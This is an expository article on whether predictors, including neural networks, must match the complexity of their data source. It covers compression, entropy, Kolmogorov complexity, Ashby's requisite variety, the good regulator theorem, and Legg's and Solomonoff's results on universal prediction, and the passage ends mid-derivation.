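# How much capacity a model needs to predict a data source: compression, complexity and variety in neural networks

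## What it means for a model to match the complexity of its data

A predictor is any rule that gives probabilities for the next item in a sequence based on the items already seen. Large language models and tables of letter frequencies are both predictors. The process that produces the sequence is the data source. A predictor that does well must contain some information about its source, and researchers in information theory, learning theory, the physics of complex systems and cybernetics have each tried to work out how much. It is hard to say whether a predictor must be as complex as its source, because "complex" has several exact definitions, and they give different results even on very simple examples.

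Three sources show this. The first is a fair coin that gives 0 or 1. The second repeats the same block of a million randomly drawn bits forever. The third never emits two 0s in a row. After a 1, it picks the next symbol by a fair coin toss, and after a 0, it always emits a 1. Physicists call this third source the golden mean process because each added symbol multiplies the number of permitted strings by about the golden ratio.

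### Prediction is compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a predictor, and the sender wants to transmit a sequence in as few bits as possible. Arithmetic coding does this by turning the sequence into a single number between 0 and 1. The sender starts with the full interval and divides it into pieces, one for each possible next symbol, with widths proportional to the predictor's probabilities. The piece for the actual symbol becomes the new interval, which the sender divides in the same way for the next symbol.

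To encode the string 1, 0, 1 from the source with no two 0s in a row, the sender assigns the lower piece of each interval to 0 and the upper piece to 1. The first 1 has probability ½, which leaves the interval from 0.5 to 1. The 0 also has probability ½, which leaves 0.5 to 0.75. The final 1 has probability 1, so the interval does not shrink. The binary digits 10 identify exactly this interval, so the message takes two bits. The receiver makes the same cuts with the same predictor and recovers each symbol from the piece that contains the number.

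Each symbol multiplies the width of the interval by its probability $p$, and it takes about $\log_2(1/w)$ bits to specify a number inside an interval of width $w$. A symbol therefore adds $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is one bit at $p = 1/2$, ten bits at $p = 1/1024$, and zero if the symbol was certain. Rounding typically adds less than 2 bits for an entire sequence, according to *Lossless Compression* (2025).

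The total number of bits used to encode the symbols is the code length of the data, and it equals the predictor's total log loss in base 2. Developers minimise the same loss when they pretrain a language model, so pretraining is a search for a good compressor, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Any compressor can also be turned into a predictor. To do this, one appends each candidate symbol to the text so far, measures how many bits the compressed file grows by, and assigns the symbol a probability of 2 to the minus that number, rescaled if necessary so that the probabilities sum to one. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and were able to generate images, though poor ones.

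Code length is now a practical measure of language models. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, scored 80 models on text collected in July 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Gemma-4-31B, a model with 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compressed English encyclopedia articles to 6.98% of their original size, or about 0.56 bits per byte. That figure excludes the space needed to store the model, which is reasonable for ranking predictors but leaves out half the problem of how much information a predictor must contain.

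### Entropy and cross-entropy

Entropy is the average code length under the best possible predictor. For a random symbol $X$ with probabilities $P(x)$ it is

$$H(X) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}.$$

Symbols in a sequence may depend on one another, so the useful quantity is the entropy rate $h$, the uncertainty that remains about the next symbol when the whole past is known. The fair coin has an entropy rate of 1 bit per symbol. The repeating block has an entropy rate of 0, since one full cycle determines everything that follows.

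In the source with no two 0s in a row, every 0 follows a 1, and half of all 1s are followed by a 0. 0s are therefore half as common as 1s, so a third of the symbols are 0 and two thirds are 1. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after a 1, and is always 1 after a 0. The entropy rate is therefore $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{2}{3}$ bit per symbol, the value given in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*. A predictor that uses only the symbol frequencies has an average log loss of 0.918 bits per symbol. Tracking whether the last symbol was a 0 reduces this loss by about a quarter of a bit.

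Real predictors have some distribution $Q$ in place of the true $P$. Their average cost is the cross-entropy, which Shalizi, in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, splits into two terms:

$$H(P,Q) = H(P) + D(P\|Q).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$. The first term, the entropy of $P$, is the same for every model. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.9 on a fair coin has an average loss of 1.74 bits per toss, and 0.74 bits of that come from the predictor's error.

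Delétang and colleagues tested several compressors on a gigabyte of random data, which, like a series of fair coin flips, has no pattern to learn. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, produced output 100.8% of the original size, so it had no advantage over the file utility gzip, whose output was 100.0% or 100.1%. A transformer (the standard language-model architecture) with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia text, produced 224.0% because it kept assigning high probabilities to continuations that would have made sense in Wikipedia.

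### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a single string, unlike entropy, which is a property of a source's probability distribution. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of Kolmogorov complexity, in which $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and halts. Changing the programming language changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. This constant matters little for long strings but can dominate $K(x)$ for short ones.

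Most strings have no short program, because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but only about $2^{n-k}$ programs that are $k$ bits shorter. At most a fraction of roughly $2^{-k}$ of the strings can therefore shrink by $k$ bits, and fewer than one in a thousand can shrink by even ten. No procedure can compute $K$, the length of the shortest program, for an arbitrary string. The size of a compressed file plus its decompressor gives an upper bound, but there is no general way to tell how far that bound is above $K$. Shalizi harshly criticizes papers that report gzip output as an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a short program can generate a long run of the digits of π, but gzip finds no pattern in them.

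For a stationary source, the expected value of $K$ per symbol tends to the entropy rate as the sequence grows. The two measures agree in this limit, but the limit doesn't reflect the million bits in the repeating block, because a fixed number of bits divided by the sequence's growing length goes to zero.

The ranking of the three sources by complexity depends on how many symbols they have produced. Ignoring the few bits of program common to all three, the coin and the repeating block each have a complexity of about a million bits after a million symbols, and the source with no two 0s in a row has about 667,000. After that, the block's complexity barely grows, because the program only has to repeat the block. The source with no two 0s in a row overtakes it at 1.5 million symbols. At ten million symbols, the complexities are about 10 million bits for the coin, 6.7 million for the source with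 no two 0s in a row, and 1 million for the block.

These figures all describe the output, but the process that produces the output has its own description. A program that simulates a fair coin, given a supply of random bits, is one line long. The rule against two 0s adds another line. A program for the repeating block has to contain the block, so by this measure the repeating block is by far the most complex of the three sources, even though it has zero entropy. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, regard the confusion of complexity with randomness as the essential difficulty of the subject, because a random string needs a long description even when the physical process that made it is very simple. They argue that the intuitive notion of complexity concerns the process.

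| | Fair coin | Repeating block | No two 0s in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate, bits per symbol | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Kolmogorov complexity of the first 10 million symbols | about 10 million bits | about 1 million bits | about 6.7 million bits |
| Length of a program for the source itself | a line | about 1 million bits | two lines |
| Running memory for ideal prediction | none | about 20 bits if the program holds the block | 1 bit |

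### The two-part code

A receiver cannot decode the data without the predictor, so the description length should include the predictor as well. The length of a two-part code is the number of bits that specify a model plus the number of bits that encode the data with that model's probabilities. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed, selects the model with the smallest total.

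Under a fair-coin model, a sequence of ten million symbols with no two 0s in a row takes 10 million bits to encode, and the model itself takes almost none to describe. A model with the correct symbol frequencies reduces the encoded data to 9.18 million bits. A model with the full rule reduces it to 6.67 million and takes perhaps a few dozen extra bits to describe. For a sequence of ten symbols, those extra bits would exceed the savings.

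Data that repeats a random block of a million bits can be described by very different models. One model contains the block, so it takes a million bits to state and leaves nothing to encode. Another is a single instruction to treat the first million symbols as coin tosses and then copy whatever came a million symbols earlier. This model takes a few dozen bits to state, and encoding the data takes a million more. The totals are almost equal, but the first model is tens of thousands of times longer than the second. A short total description therefore doesn't by itself determine how much of that description has to be in the model.

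The split also depends on how models are encoded. Shalizi notes that reserving a one-bit codeword for a model tailored to a particular data set can reduce that data set's total to one bit. That model would predict new data very badly. In practice the method works because statisticians choose encodings that give short codes to models they expect to generalise.

With large networks the model term dominates. On enwik9, a file with the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump from 2006, Chinchilla 70B got the text down to 8.3% of its size. Delétang and colleagues then added the parameters at two bytes each, and the total became 14,008.3%. gzip, whose program is tiny, stands at 32.3%. At those rates the text would have to run to something like 580 gigabytes before Chinchilla with its parameters beat gzip. (The 8.3% may also flatter the model, since its training data included Wikipedia.)

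Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes are one way to specify the network, and there may be much shorter ones, so the figure should not be read as the amount of information the model needed. The top-ranked program in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which uses the same text file, is nncp. It uses a transformer, but its archive contains no parameters. It belongs to a line of compressors that start from a fixed pseudo-random network and train it on the text as they encode it; the decoder repeats the same training on the text it has already recovered. The archive and the zipped program together take up 107.3 million bytes, under 11% of the original. Anyone with those bytes can reconstruct both the text and the trained network, however many parameters the network has.

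### Four things that "capacity" can mean

Developers usually quote a network's parameter count, which limits what the network can store but is only a crude guide to what it does store. The number of bits that each parameter can hold about the training data has to be measured. Parameter count also doesn't determine how flexible a family of models is. Learning theorists measure flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, roughly the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way, and Shalizi mentions families with a single parameter whose dimension is infinite.

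A predictor's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it. This number can be far smaller than the size of the predictor's parameter file, as nncp shows.

Running memory is what the predictor retains of the past from one step to the next. The coin requires none. The source with no two 0s requires one bit, for whether the last symbol was a 0. For the repeating block the answer depends on the program. If the program contains the block, the predictor only has to track its position, and $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$ is about 20 bits. If the program only copies, the running memory has to hold the whole block. The million bits have moved from the program into the memory, and no ideal predictor of this source avoids having them somewhere. (The general theory sorts pasts into causal states, classes that give the same probabilities for the future.)

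Language models also differ in running memory. An attention-based model can use every earlier token in its context, while a recurrent one carries a fixed-size state forward. Tan and colleagues compared the recurrent RWKV7-G1J-7.2B with the attention-based Qwen3-8B-Base on scientific papers. The recurrent model compressed better by 0.067 percentage points between the first and second kibibyte of a document, but worse by 0.367 points between 16 and 32 kibibytes. The fixed-size state is a plausible cause, but probably not the only one, since recurrent models trained on longer contexts fell behind less.

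Computing time is another separate resource. By Mahoney's figures, nncp took about 242 microseconds per byte, or about 67 hours for the file, and used 7,600 megabytes of memory. gzip took under two minutes and used 1.6 megabytes, but its archive was three times as large. Contests meant to encourage practical programs therefore limit each resource separately. The Hutter Prize, or *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, allows less than 10 gigabytes of memory and less than 50 hours on enwik9. Its record from September 2024 is 110.8 million bytes, including the decompressor.

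Whether data counts as random also depends on how much time the predictor has to compute. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long output. The Kolmogorov complexity of that output is tiny, since the seed and the generator reproduce it. But Finzi and colleagues explain that if the generator is cryptographically secure, no predictor that runs in polynomial time and lacks the seed can do noticeably better than guessing, just as with the fair coin.

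The guess that a predictor must be as complex as its source thus splits into four questions, whose answers can differ for the same source. How long must a program be to predict well? How much of the past must it keep in memory as it runs? How many bits about the data must its parameters store? How much computation does it need, given that a predictor with less time may need a longer program?

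## Ashby's law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem

The idea that a system must match the complexity of what it deals with is older than large neural networks. Its best-known versions come from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. The law of requisite variety concerns how many responses a controller needs. The good regulator theorem supposedly shows that a controller must model what it controls. Both are about control rather than prediction, and both prove less than their popular summaries imply.

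### The law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states or moves a system has, or the logarithm of that number. He described regulation as a game. Player D makes a move, which represents a disturbance, and player R, the regulator, sees it and responds. A table fixes the outcome of each pair of moves, and R tries to keep the outcomes within an acceptable set.

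Take a dial with six positions in a circle, numbered 0 to 5, that starts at 0. A disturbance pushes it forward by 0 to 5 places. The regulator sees the push and can turn the dial back by 0, 1 or 2 places. The table gives the dial's final position.

| Push | Turn back 0 | Turn back 1 | Turn back 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | **0** | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 |
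| 4 | 4 | **3** | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | **3** |

No position occurs twice in a column, because different pushes followed by the same response leave the dial in different positions. The dial can therefore end in the same position after two different pushes only if the regulator responds to them differently. The regulator can return the dial to position 0 after pushes of 0, 1 and 2, but that uses all three responses, so after a push of 3 the dial has to end somewhere else. At best, the regulator can confine the dial to two positions, as in the bold cells.

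Ashby's general argument works the same way. If a table has $r$ rows and $c$ columns and no column repeats an outcome, each outcome can cover at most $c$ rows, so at least $r/c$ different outcomes remain. In logarithms,

$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{responses}}.$$

For the dial, the bound is 2.58 bits minus 1.58 bits, or one bit, which corresponds to the two remaining positions. No regulator can do better than this bound, and with a different table of the same size it might do worse. Ashby stressed that the law follows from the possible arrangements of a table and does not depend on experiment, so no new device could overturn it.

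Some variety disappears without any action by the regulator. A tortoise's shell, in Ashby's example, turns many kinds of blows and bites into the same negligible disturbance of the tissue inside. If each outcome can occur up to $k$ times in a column, the bound becomes

$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{responses}} - K, \qquad K = \log_2 k.$$

Suppose the dial has three wide notches, so that positions 0 and 1 settle into the same notch, as do 2 and 3, and 4 and 5. The regulator can turn the dial back by 0, 2 or 4 places. Each notch now occurs twice in every column, so $K$ is one bit and the lower bound falls to zero. The regulator can reach this bound, controlling all six disturbances completely with only three responses. It turns the dial back by 0 after pushes of 0 and 1, by 2 after pushes of 2 and 3, and by 4 after pushes of 4 and 5.

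In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web), Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) reject the common version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, because that version leaves out $K$. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a fairly complex environment.

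Ashby also proved the law for entropies, which makes it clearer what the law limits. Let $D$, $R$ and $E$ be the disturbance, response and outcome. Suppose that, once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance: $H(E|R) \ge H(D|R)$. Then

$$H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) \le H(R) + H(E|R) \le H(R) + H(E),$$

and rearranging gives

$$H(E) \ge H(D) - \big[H(R) - H(R|D)\big].$$

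The bracketed term is the mutual information between disturbance and response, the number of bits the response carries about the disturbance. A regulator that responds at random has plenty of variety but removes none of the uncertainty. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. In one of his exercises, an insect has a hundred optic nerve fibres, each able to carry 20 bits per second, and faces ten independent dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any given second. The dangers amount to at most 10 bits per second, well within the nerve's capacity of 2,000 bits per second.

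Ashby's law constrains how much variety passes through the regulator at each move, but not the length of the regulator's program. For example, full control of a dial with a million positions and a million available responses takes about 20 bits of variety, but the program can be a single line that turns the dial back as far as the push moved it. The regulator doesn't have to remember earlier pushes.

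### What Conant and Ashby proved

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) made the much stronger claim that their theorem made model-making compulsory rather than optional, and that the brain must therefore model its environment. The article has been cited over 1,700 times, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

The good regulator theorem concerns a system that is in state $s$ with a fixed probability $p(s)$. The regulator responds with $r$ according to probabilities $p(r|s)$, and a fixed function of $r$ and $s$ determines the outcome $z$. Regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. The theorem is that the simplest regulator to achieve this minimum always gives the same response $r = h(s)$ to a given state $s$.

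The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one that leads to $z_2$. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy. This is impossible, because an optimal regulator already achieves the lowest possible entropy. So in each state, all the responses that the regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. Any remaining randomness in its choice of response has no effect on the outcome, and removing it leaves a function from states to responses.

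On the six-position dial with equally likely pushes, the strategy in bold gives an outcome entropy of 1 bit, the minimum. If the regulator instead tosses a coin after a push of 3 to decide whether to leave the dial at 3 or turn it back to 1, the entropy rises to 1.33 bits.

"Simplest" here only means free of pointless randomness. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators could do equally well without being models in their sense, and called them unnecessarily complex. So the phrase "every good regulator" overstates their result.

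The word "model" is a bigger problem. Conant and Ashby's abstract describes the regulator as isomorphic to the system, which suggests a one-to-one correspondence, but the proof only shows that the regulator's response is a function of the system's state, and a function can give the same response to different states. In the bold strategy, pushes of 0 and 3 get the same response, so you can't tell from the response which push occurred. The function can even be constant. If a spring always returned the dial to 0, a regulator that never moved would be optimal and free of randomness, so it would count as a model of the system even though its response didn't depend on the system's state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) likewise notes that a good regulator may give the same output for every input.

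The entropy criterion also doesn't specify a target value. A regulator that always leaves the dial at 1 or 4 achieves the same minimum entropy of 1 bit, even though the dial never reaches 0.

The proof also gives the regulator direct access to the system's state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator could copy that state to its output and count as a model without inferring anything. The set-up doesn't require the regulator to have any memory. The theorem also constrains only input and output, so a lookup table satisfies it as well as a detailed simulation does. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial, which seems fair for what the 1970 proof establishes. The more interesting question is which extra assumptions would force a regulator to contain something worth calling a model.

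### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth first drops the assumption that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state $S$. The regulator receives an observation $X$, which may be only partial evidence about $S$, and maximises expected utility. The best action then depends on $X$ only through the posterior distribution $P(S|X)$, the probabilities of the possible states given the observation. Two observations with the same posterior lead to the same decision problem, so a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way.

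*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* argues that a similar result holds for regulators that minimise entropy. For these regulators, the best action after one observation can depend on what the regulator does after others, because a mixture of several low-entropy distributions can have high entropy. In both versions, the regulator acts as if it computed the posterior and then chose a response, but it need not compute the posterior internally.

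Wentworth's main repair adds a storage step, in which the regulator receives $X$ and keeps some information $M$ about it. Later it receives a second input $Y$, which determines the task, and it must act on $M$ and $Y$ alone. He assumes that the regulator acts optimally, that $M$ contains as little information as optimal action allows, and that the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different posteriors have different best strategies for some $Y$. Under these assumptions, $M$ must correspond one-to-one with the posterior $P(S|X)$.

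$M$ must distinguish two observations if they have different posteriors, because some later task requires different actions for them. Distinguishing observations with the same posterior would waste information, since no task requires different actions for them.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.3 or 0.7, each equally likely beforehand. A gambler watches ten tosses and can then bet on the next one. If the gambler knows in advance that the bet will be at even odds, one bit of memory is enough to record whether to bet on heads or tails. If the odds can take any value and aren't known until after the ten tosses, the gambler needs a fuller model and has to remember the number of heads, because each count gives a different probability for the next toss. This takes eleven memory states, compared with two for the even-odds bet and 1,024 for remembering the whole sequence.

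Wentworth's theorem is a real result about running memory, but it depends heavily on the assumption that storage is scarce. With unlimited storage, the gambler could write down all ten tosses and wait until the bet arrived to work out a probability. The one-to-one correspondence also permits any encoding, so eleven arbitrary labels would count as the posterior. Training a neural network is similar in that the training data come first, the parameters have to hold whatever is useful, and the test questions come later. But ordinary training doesn't find the parameters that store the least possible information, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

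### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but they use a weaker notion of having a model. The agent's internal state determines its action, which affects the environment. The agent then receives a sensor reading, and its state updates. An observer decides which joint states of agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good joint states that the system never leaves once inside.

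For each internal state of the agent, the observer can then list the environment states that occur with it in that set. Virgo and colleagues treat this list as the agent's belief. They prove that the beliefs update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new list includes every environment state compatible with the old list and the new evidence. The new list may also include other states, so the agent can forget information.

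A thermostat controls a heater in a room that warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off. It switches the heater on when the room reaches 20 °C and off when it reaches 24 °C. Once this cycle is established, the room is between 20 and 23 °C whenever the heater is on, and between 21 and 24 °C whenever it is off. An observer can therefore read the heater's single bit of state as a belief about the temperature. When the sensor detects 24 °C, a perfect reasoner would know the exact temperature, but the thermostat's new "belief" is only that it lies between 21 and 24 °C.

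A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything. Under Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the thermostat does have a model, though in a very thin sense. They also apply the theorem to a doorstop, which has only one internal state. The observer can attribute to it a complete model of its surroundings, but the "belief" never changes, and they call this interpretation trivial. The attributed model can be as complicated as the environment however simple the agent is, so the model's size does not indicate the agent's capacity. The theorem covers only deterministic systems in discrete time.

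### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach a much stronger conclusion in *General agents contain world models* by assuming that the agent is competent at many tasks. Their environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent always sees the current state. For each state and action, every possible next state has a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action.

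A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability. If the true probability is $p$, the estimate is off by at most

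$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

They extract these estimates by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which option it pursues. For example, suppose a robot's gripper picks up a part with an unknown probability $p$. The robot can satisfy its goal by getting either at most $k$ successes in a series of attempts or more than $k$, but it has to choose one option in advance. A competent robot tends to choose the more likely option. The value of $k$ at which the robot switches options gives an estimate of $p$, and longer series give finer estimates.

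For a transition with probability ½, an agent with no failures at depth 51 determines the probability to within 0.1, and one with no failures at depth 5,001 to within 0.01. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore contain almost no information about the probabilities of rare transitions.

The result requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also consider agents that are optimal only for goals they must achieve in the next step. They construct one such policy that is optimal for every possible value of a transition probability, so its behaviour gives no information about that value.

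They also tested the extraction on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the recovered probabilities. Still, the average error in these probabilities fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed low. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a very small environment.

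The theorem has a direct consequence for description length. A single fixed algorithm converts any such policy into estimates of the transition probabilities, so the shortest program for the policy, plus the algorithm, is also a program for those estimates. The policy therefore can't be much simpler than the model it determines. It can still be short if the environment follows simple rules, however many states there are. The result also leaves open where the model sits in the agent and whether the agent uses it to plan. (Probes of trained networks look for such models in a network's internal activity, whereas this algorithm uses only behaviour.)

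The theorem applied only to fully visible environments, which was a serious limitation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partially observable environments and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model of their environment.

### Why the law does not carry over to prediction

A predictor does not cancel disturbances. The dial's regulator changes where the dial ends up, but forecasting heads has no effect on the coin. Heylighen and Joslyn describe control as the opposite of information transmission, because control blocks variety and transmission preserves it. Prediction is like transmission in this respect, because a receiver with the same predictor can decode every symbol.

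Ashby's regulator observes the disturbance before it responds, but a predictor has to guess from past symbols alone. The analogy is therefore imperfect even if the next symbol is treated as the disturbance, the guess as the response and the error as the outcome. The entropy form of the law still holds, and it implies that a guess can remove no more uncertainty than the information it carries about the next symbol. For a fair coin this limit is zero, however many responses the predictor has. For the source that never emits two 0s in a row, it is about a quarter of a bit.

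When a source repeats a block of a million random bits, a predictor that knows the block removes all the uncertainty with only two responses, 0 and 1. Counting responses therefore leaves out nearly all the information the predictor has to store, which is the block itself.

Counting possible pasts, on the other hand, overestimates how many internal states a predictor needs. The source with no two 0s in a row can produce 17,711 different strings of 20 symbols, but a predictor needs only two states, one for each possible last symbol. Wentworth's argument gives the same answer if $X$ is the past and $S$ is the future. The posterior is then a forecast of the whole future, and a predictor with minimal memory needs separate states only for pasts that lead to different forecasts. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* revisits Conant and Ashby's article in light of computational mechanics, the field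 that makes this count of states exact.

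## How long a program must be to predict every source up to a given complexity

A short copying instruction can predict a repeating block of a million random bits, but it can't predict most other sources. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) worked out how long a program must be to predict every source up to a given complexity.

Legg's sources are infinite binary sequences that some program can generate, so they contain no true randomness. The complexity $K(\omega)$ of a sequence $\omega$ is the length of the shortest program that writes it out forever. A predictor $p$ is a program that takes any finite string of bits and always returns a guess for the next bit. It can learn to predict a sequence $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ if it makes no errors after some finite point, meaning that there is an $m$ such that

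$$p(x_1 \ldots x_n) = x_{n+1} \quad \text{for all } n \ge m.$$

Nobody has to know where that point is, and errors before it don't count. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. The results hold to within the additive constant that is usual for Kolmogorov complexity.

### Predictors for single sequences

Any single sequence has an error-free predictor that is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the sequence's shortest generator. The predictor consists of the generator and a fixed-length piece of code that counts the $n$ bits seen so far, runs the generator until it has written $n+1$ bits, and returns the last one.

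Some sequences can be predicted by programs far shorter than any that generate them. For example, a sequence of a million random bits followed by 0s forever has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that generates it has to contain the random bits. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns this sequence. It gets about half of the first million bits wrong, but these errors don't count under the definition.

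A slightly longer program learns every repeating sequence, whatever the length of the repeated block. It finds the shortest repeat length that fits the bits so far and predicts that the repetition will continue. Each wrong repeat length eventually conflicts with the data, so the program settles on a correct one.

One might hope that a clever enough short program could learn every computable sequence. Legg rules this out with a diagonal argument, which takes any predictor $p$ and builds a sequence on which $p$ is always wrong:

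1. Give $p$ the empty string, and write the opposite of its guess as the first bit.
2. Give $p$ that first bit, and write the opposite of its new guess as the second bit.
3. Continue in this way, each time giving $p$ all the bits written so far.

The resulting sequence can be very simple. Suppose $p$ is the predictor for repeating sequences and its first guess is 0. The construction then writes a 1. From then on, the only repeat length that fits the data is the length of the whole string, so $p$ guesses that the string will start again with 1, and the construction writes a 0. The sequence is therefore a 1 followed by 0s forever. Although $p$ can learn a repeating block of a million bits, it gets every bit of this sequence wrong. A program that always guesses 0 makes one error.

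A generator for the new sequence needs only $p$ and a few instructions to flip $p$'s guesses, so $K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$ for some constant $c$. Every predictor therefore fails completely on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor.

Probabilistic predictors have the same problem. The construction can estimate the probability that $p$ gives to each possible next symbol and write the less likely one. The predictor then does essentially no better than random guessing, and its code length for the sequence is at least about one bit per symbol.

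### One predictor for a whole class

The main theorem follows in two steps. Suppose $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. The diagonal argument gives a sequence $\omega$ that $p$ does not learn, so the complexity of $\omega$ must be greater than $n$. But $\omega$ is at most $c$ bits more complex than $p$. Therefore

$$n < K(\omega) \le K(p) + c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K(p) > n - c.$$

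A program that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long.

Legg also constructs a predictor that nearly achieves this bound. The basic idea is to run every program of up to $n$ bits and follow one whose output matches the data. But some programs stop writing output, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance, so a predictor that waited for every program to write its next bit might wait forever.

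Legg's predictor avoids this by storing a single number $h$, which counts the programs of up to $n$ bits that generate infinite sequences. After seeing $k$ bits, it runs all the programs in parallel until $h$ of them have written $k+1$ bits. Once $k$ is large enough, only programs that write forever get that far, so these $h$ programs are exactly the ones that generate infinite sequences. The predictor then picks one that agrees with the data and returns that program's next bit. Programs that generate other sequences eventually disagree with the data and are ruled out.

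There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs to count, so writing $h$ takes about $n+1$ bits, plus about $2\log_2(n+1)$ bits to mark where the number ends. For $n = 1{,}000$, the total is about 1,021 bits plus some fixed instructions, compared with a lower bound of 1,000 bits minus a constant.

The theorem also limits what anyone can prove about such predictors. A short program could search through all proofs in a formal system until it finds one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, and then output that predictor. The program needs to contain only the system's rules and about $\log_2 n$ bits to specify $n$. If the search succeeded for a large $n$, the program would be a short description of a predictor that, by the theorem, has no short description. So in any consistent formal system, no such proof exists beyond some value of $n$, which Legg puts on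 the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and programming language.

### Which sequences need a long predictor

The number $h$ takes up almost the whole length of Legg's predictor. It contains information about which programs run forever, not about patterns in the data. This suggests that the theorem concerns an unusual kind of difficulty.

The theorem is about the worst case over a whole class, but Legg also shows that for every $n$, there is a single sequence of complexity about $n$ that no predictor shorter than $n$ bits can learn. He builds it by applying the diagonal argument to a program that always copies the guess of whichever short predictor has made the fewest errors so far. This program is wrong at every step, so the predictor it copies is wrong too. Since there are only finitely many short predictors, each of them makes infinitely many errors.

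These hard sequences take an extremely long time to compute. Legg proves that one fixed short predictor learns every sequence whose first $n$ bits some program can generate in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large enough $n$. Given $n$ bits, this predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. It keeps the programs that reproduce the data and write at least one more bit, then predicts the next bit written by the first of them in a fixed order. The limit of $2^n$ is about $10^{90}$ steps at the 300th bit, and the proof also works with a faster-growing limit such as $2^{2^n}$.

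Legg therefore describes the sequences that need long predictors as practically impossible to compute. His lower bound is no reason to think that text, or any other natural source, needs a long program when data and time are unlimited. But the short predictor is too slow to use, since after 100 bits it could need around $10^{60}$ steps for a single guess. A limit on computing time can make the necessary program much longer.

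### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that learns every computable source, although its definition takes only a few lines. Suppose a universal computer receives random bits as its program. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the probability that the output begins with a string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{q\,:\,\text{output of } q \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

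The predictor gives the next bit $b$ the probability $M(xb)/M(x)$. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Universal Predictors* that this amounts to Bayesian inference over programs. Shorter programs start with more weight, and a program loses all its weight when its output conflicts with the data.

The predictor's error bound has a short proof. If a deterministic sequence has a generator of $K$ bits, that program alone contributes $2^{-K}$ to $M(x)$, however many bits of the sequence $x$ contains. The total code length $\log_2(1/M(x))$ can therefore never exceed $K$ bits. For a probabilistic source $\mu$, the same reasoning limits the excess over the code length of an ideal predictor that knows $\mu$:

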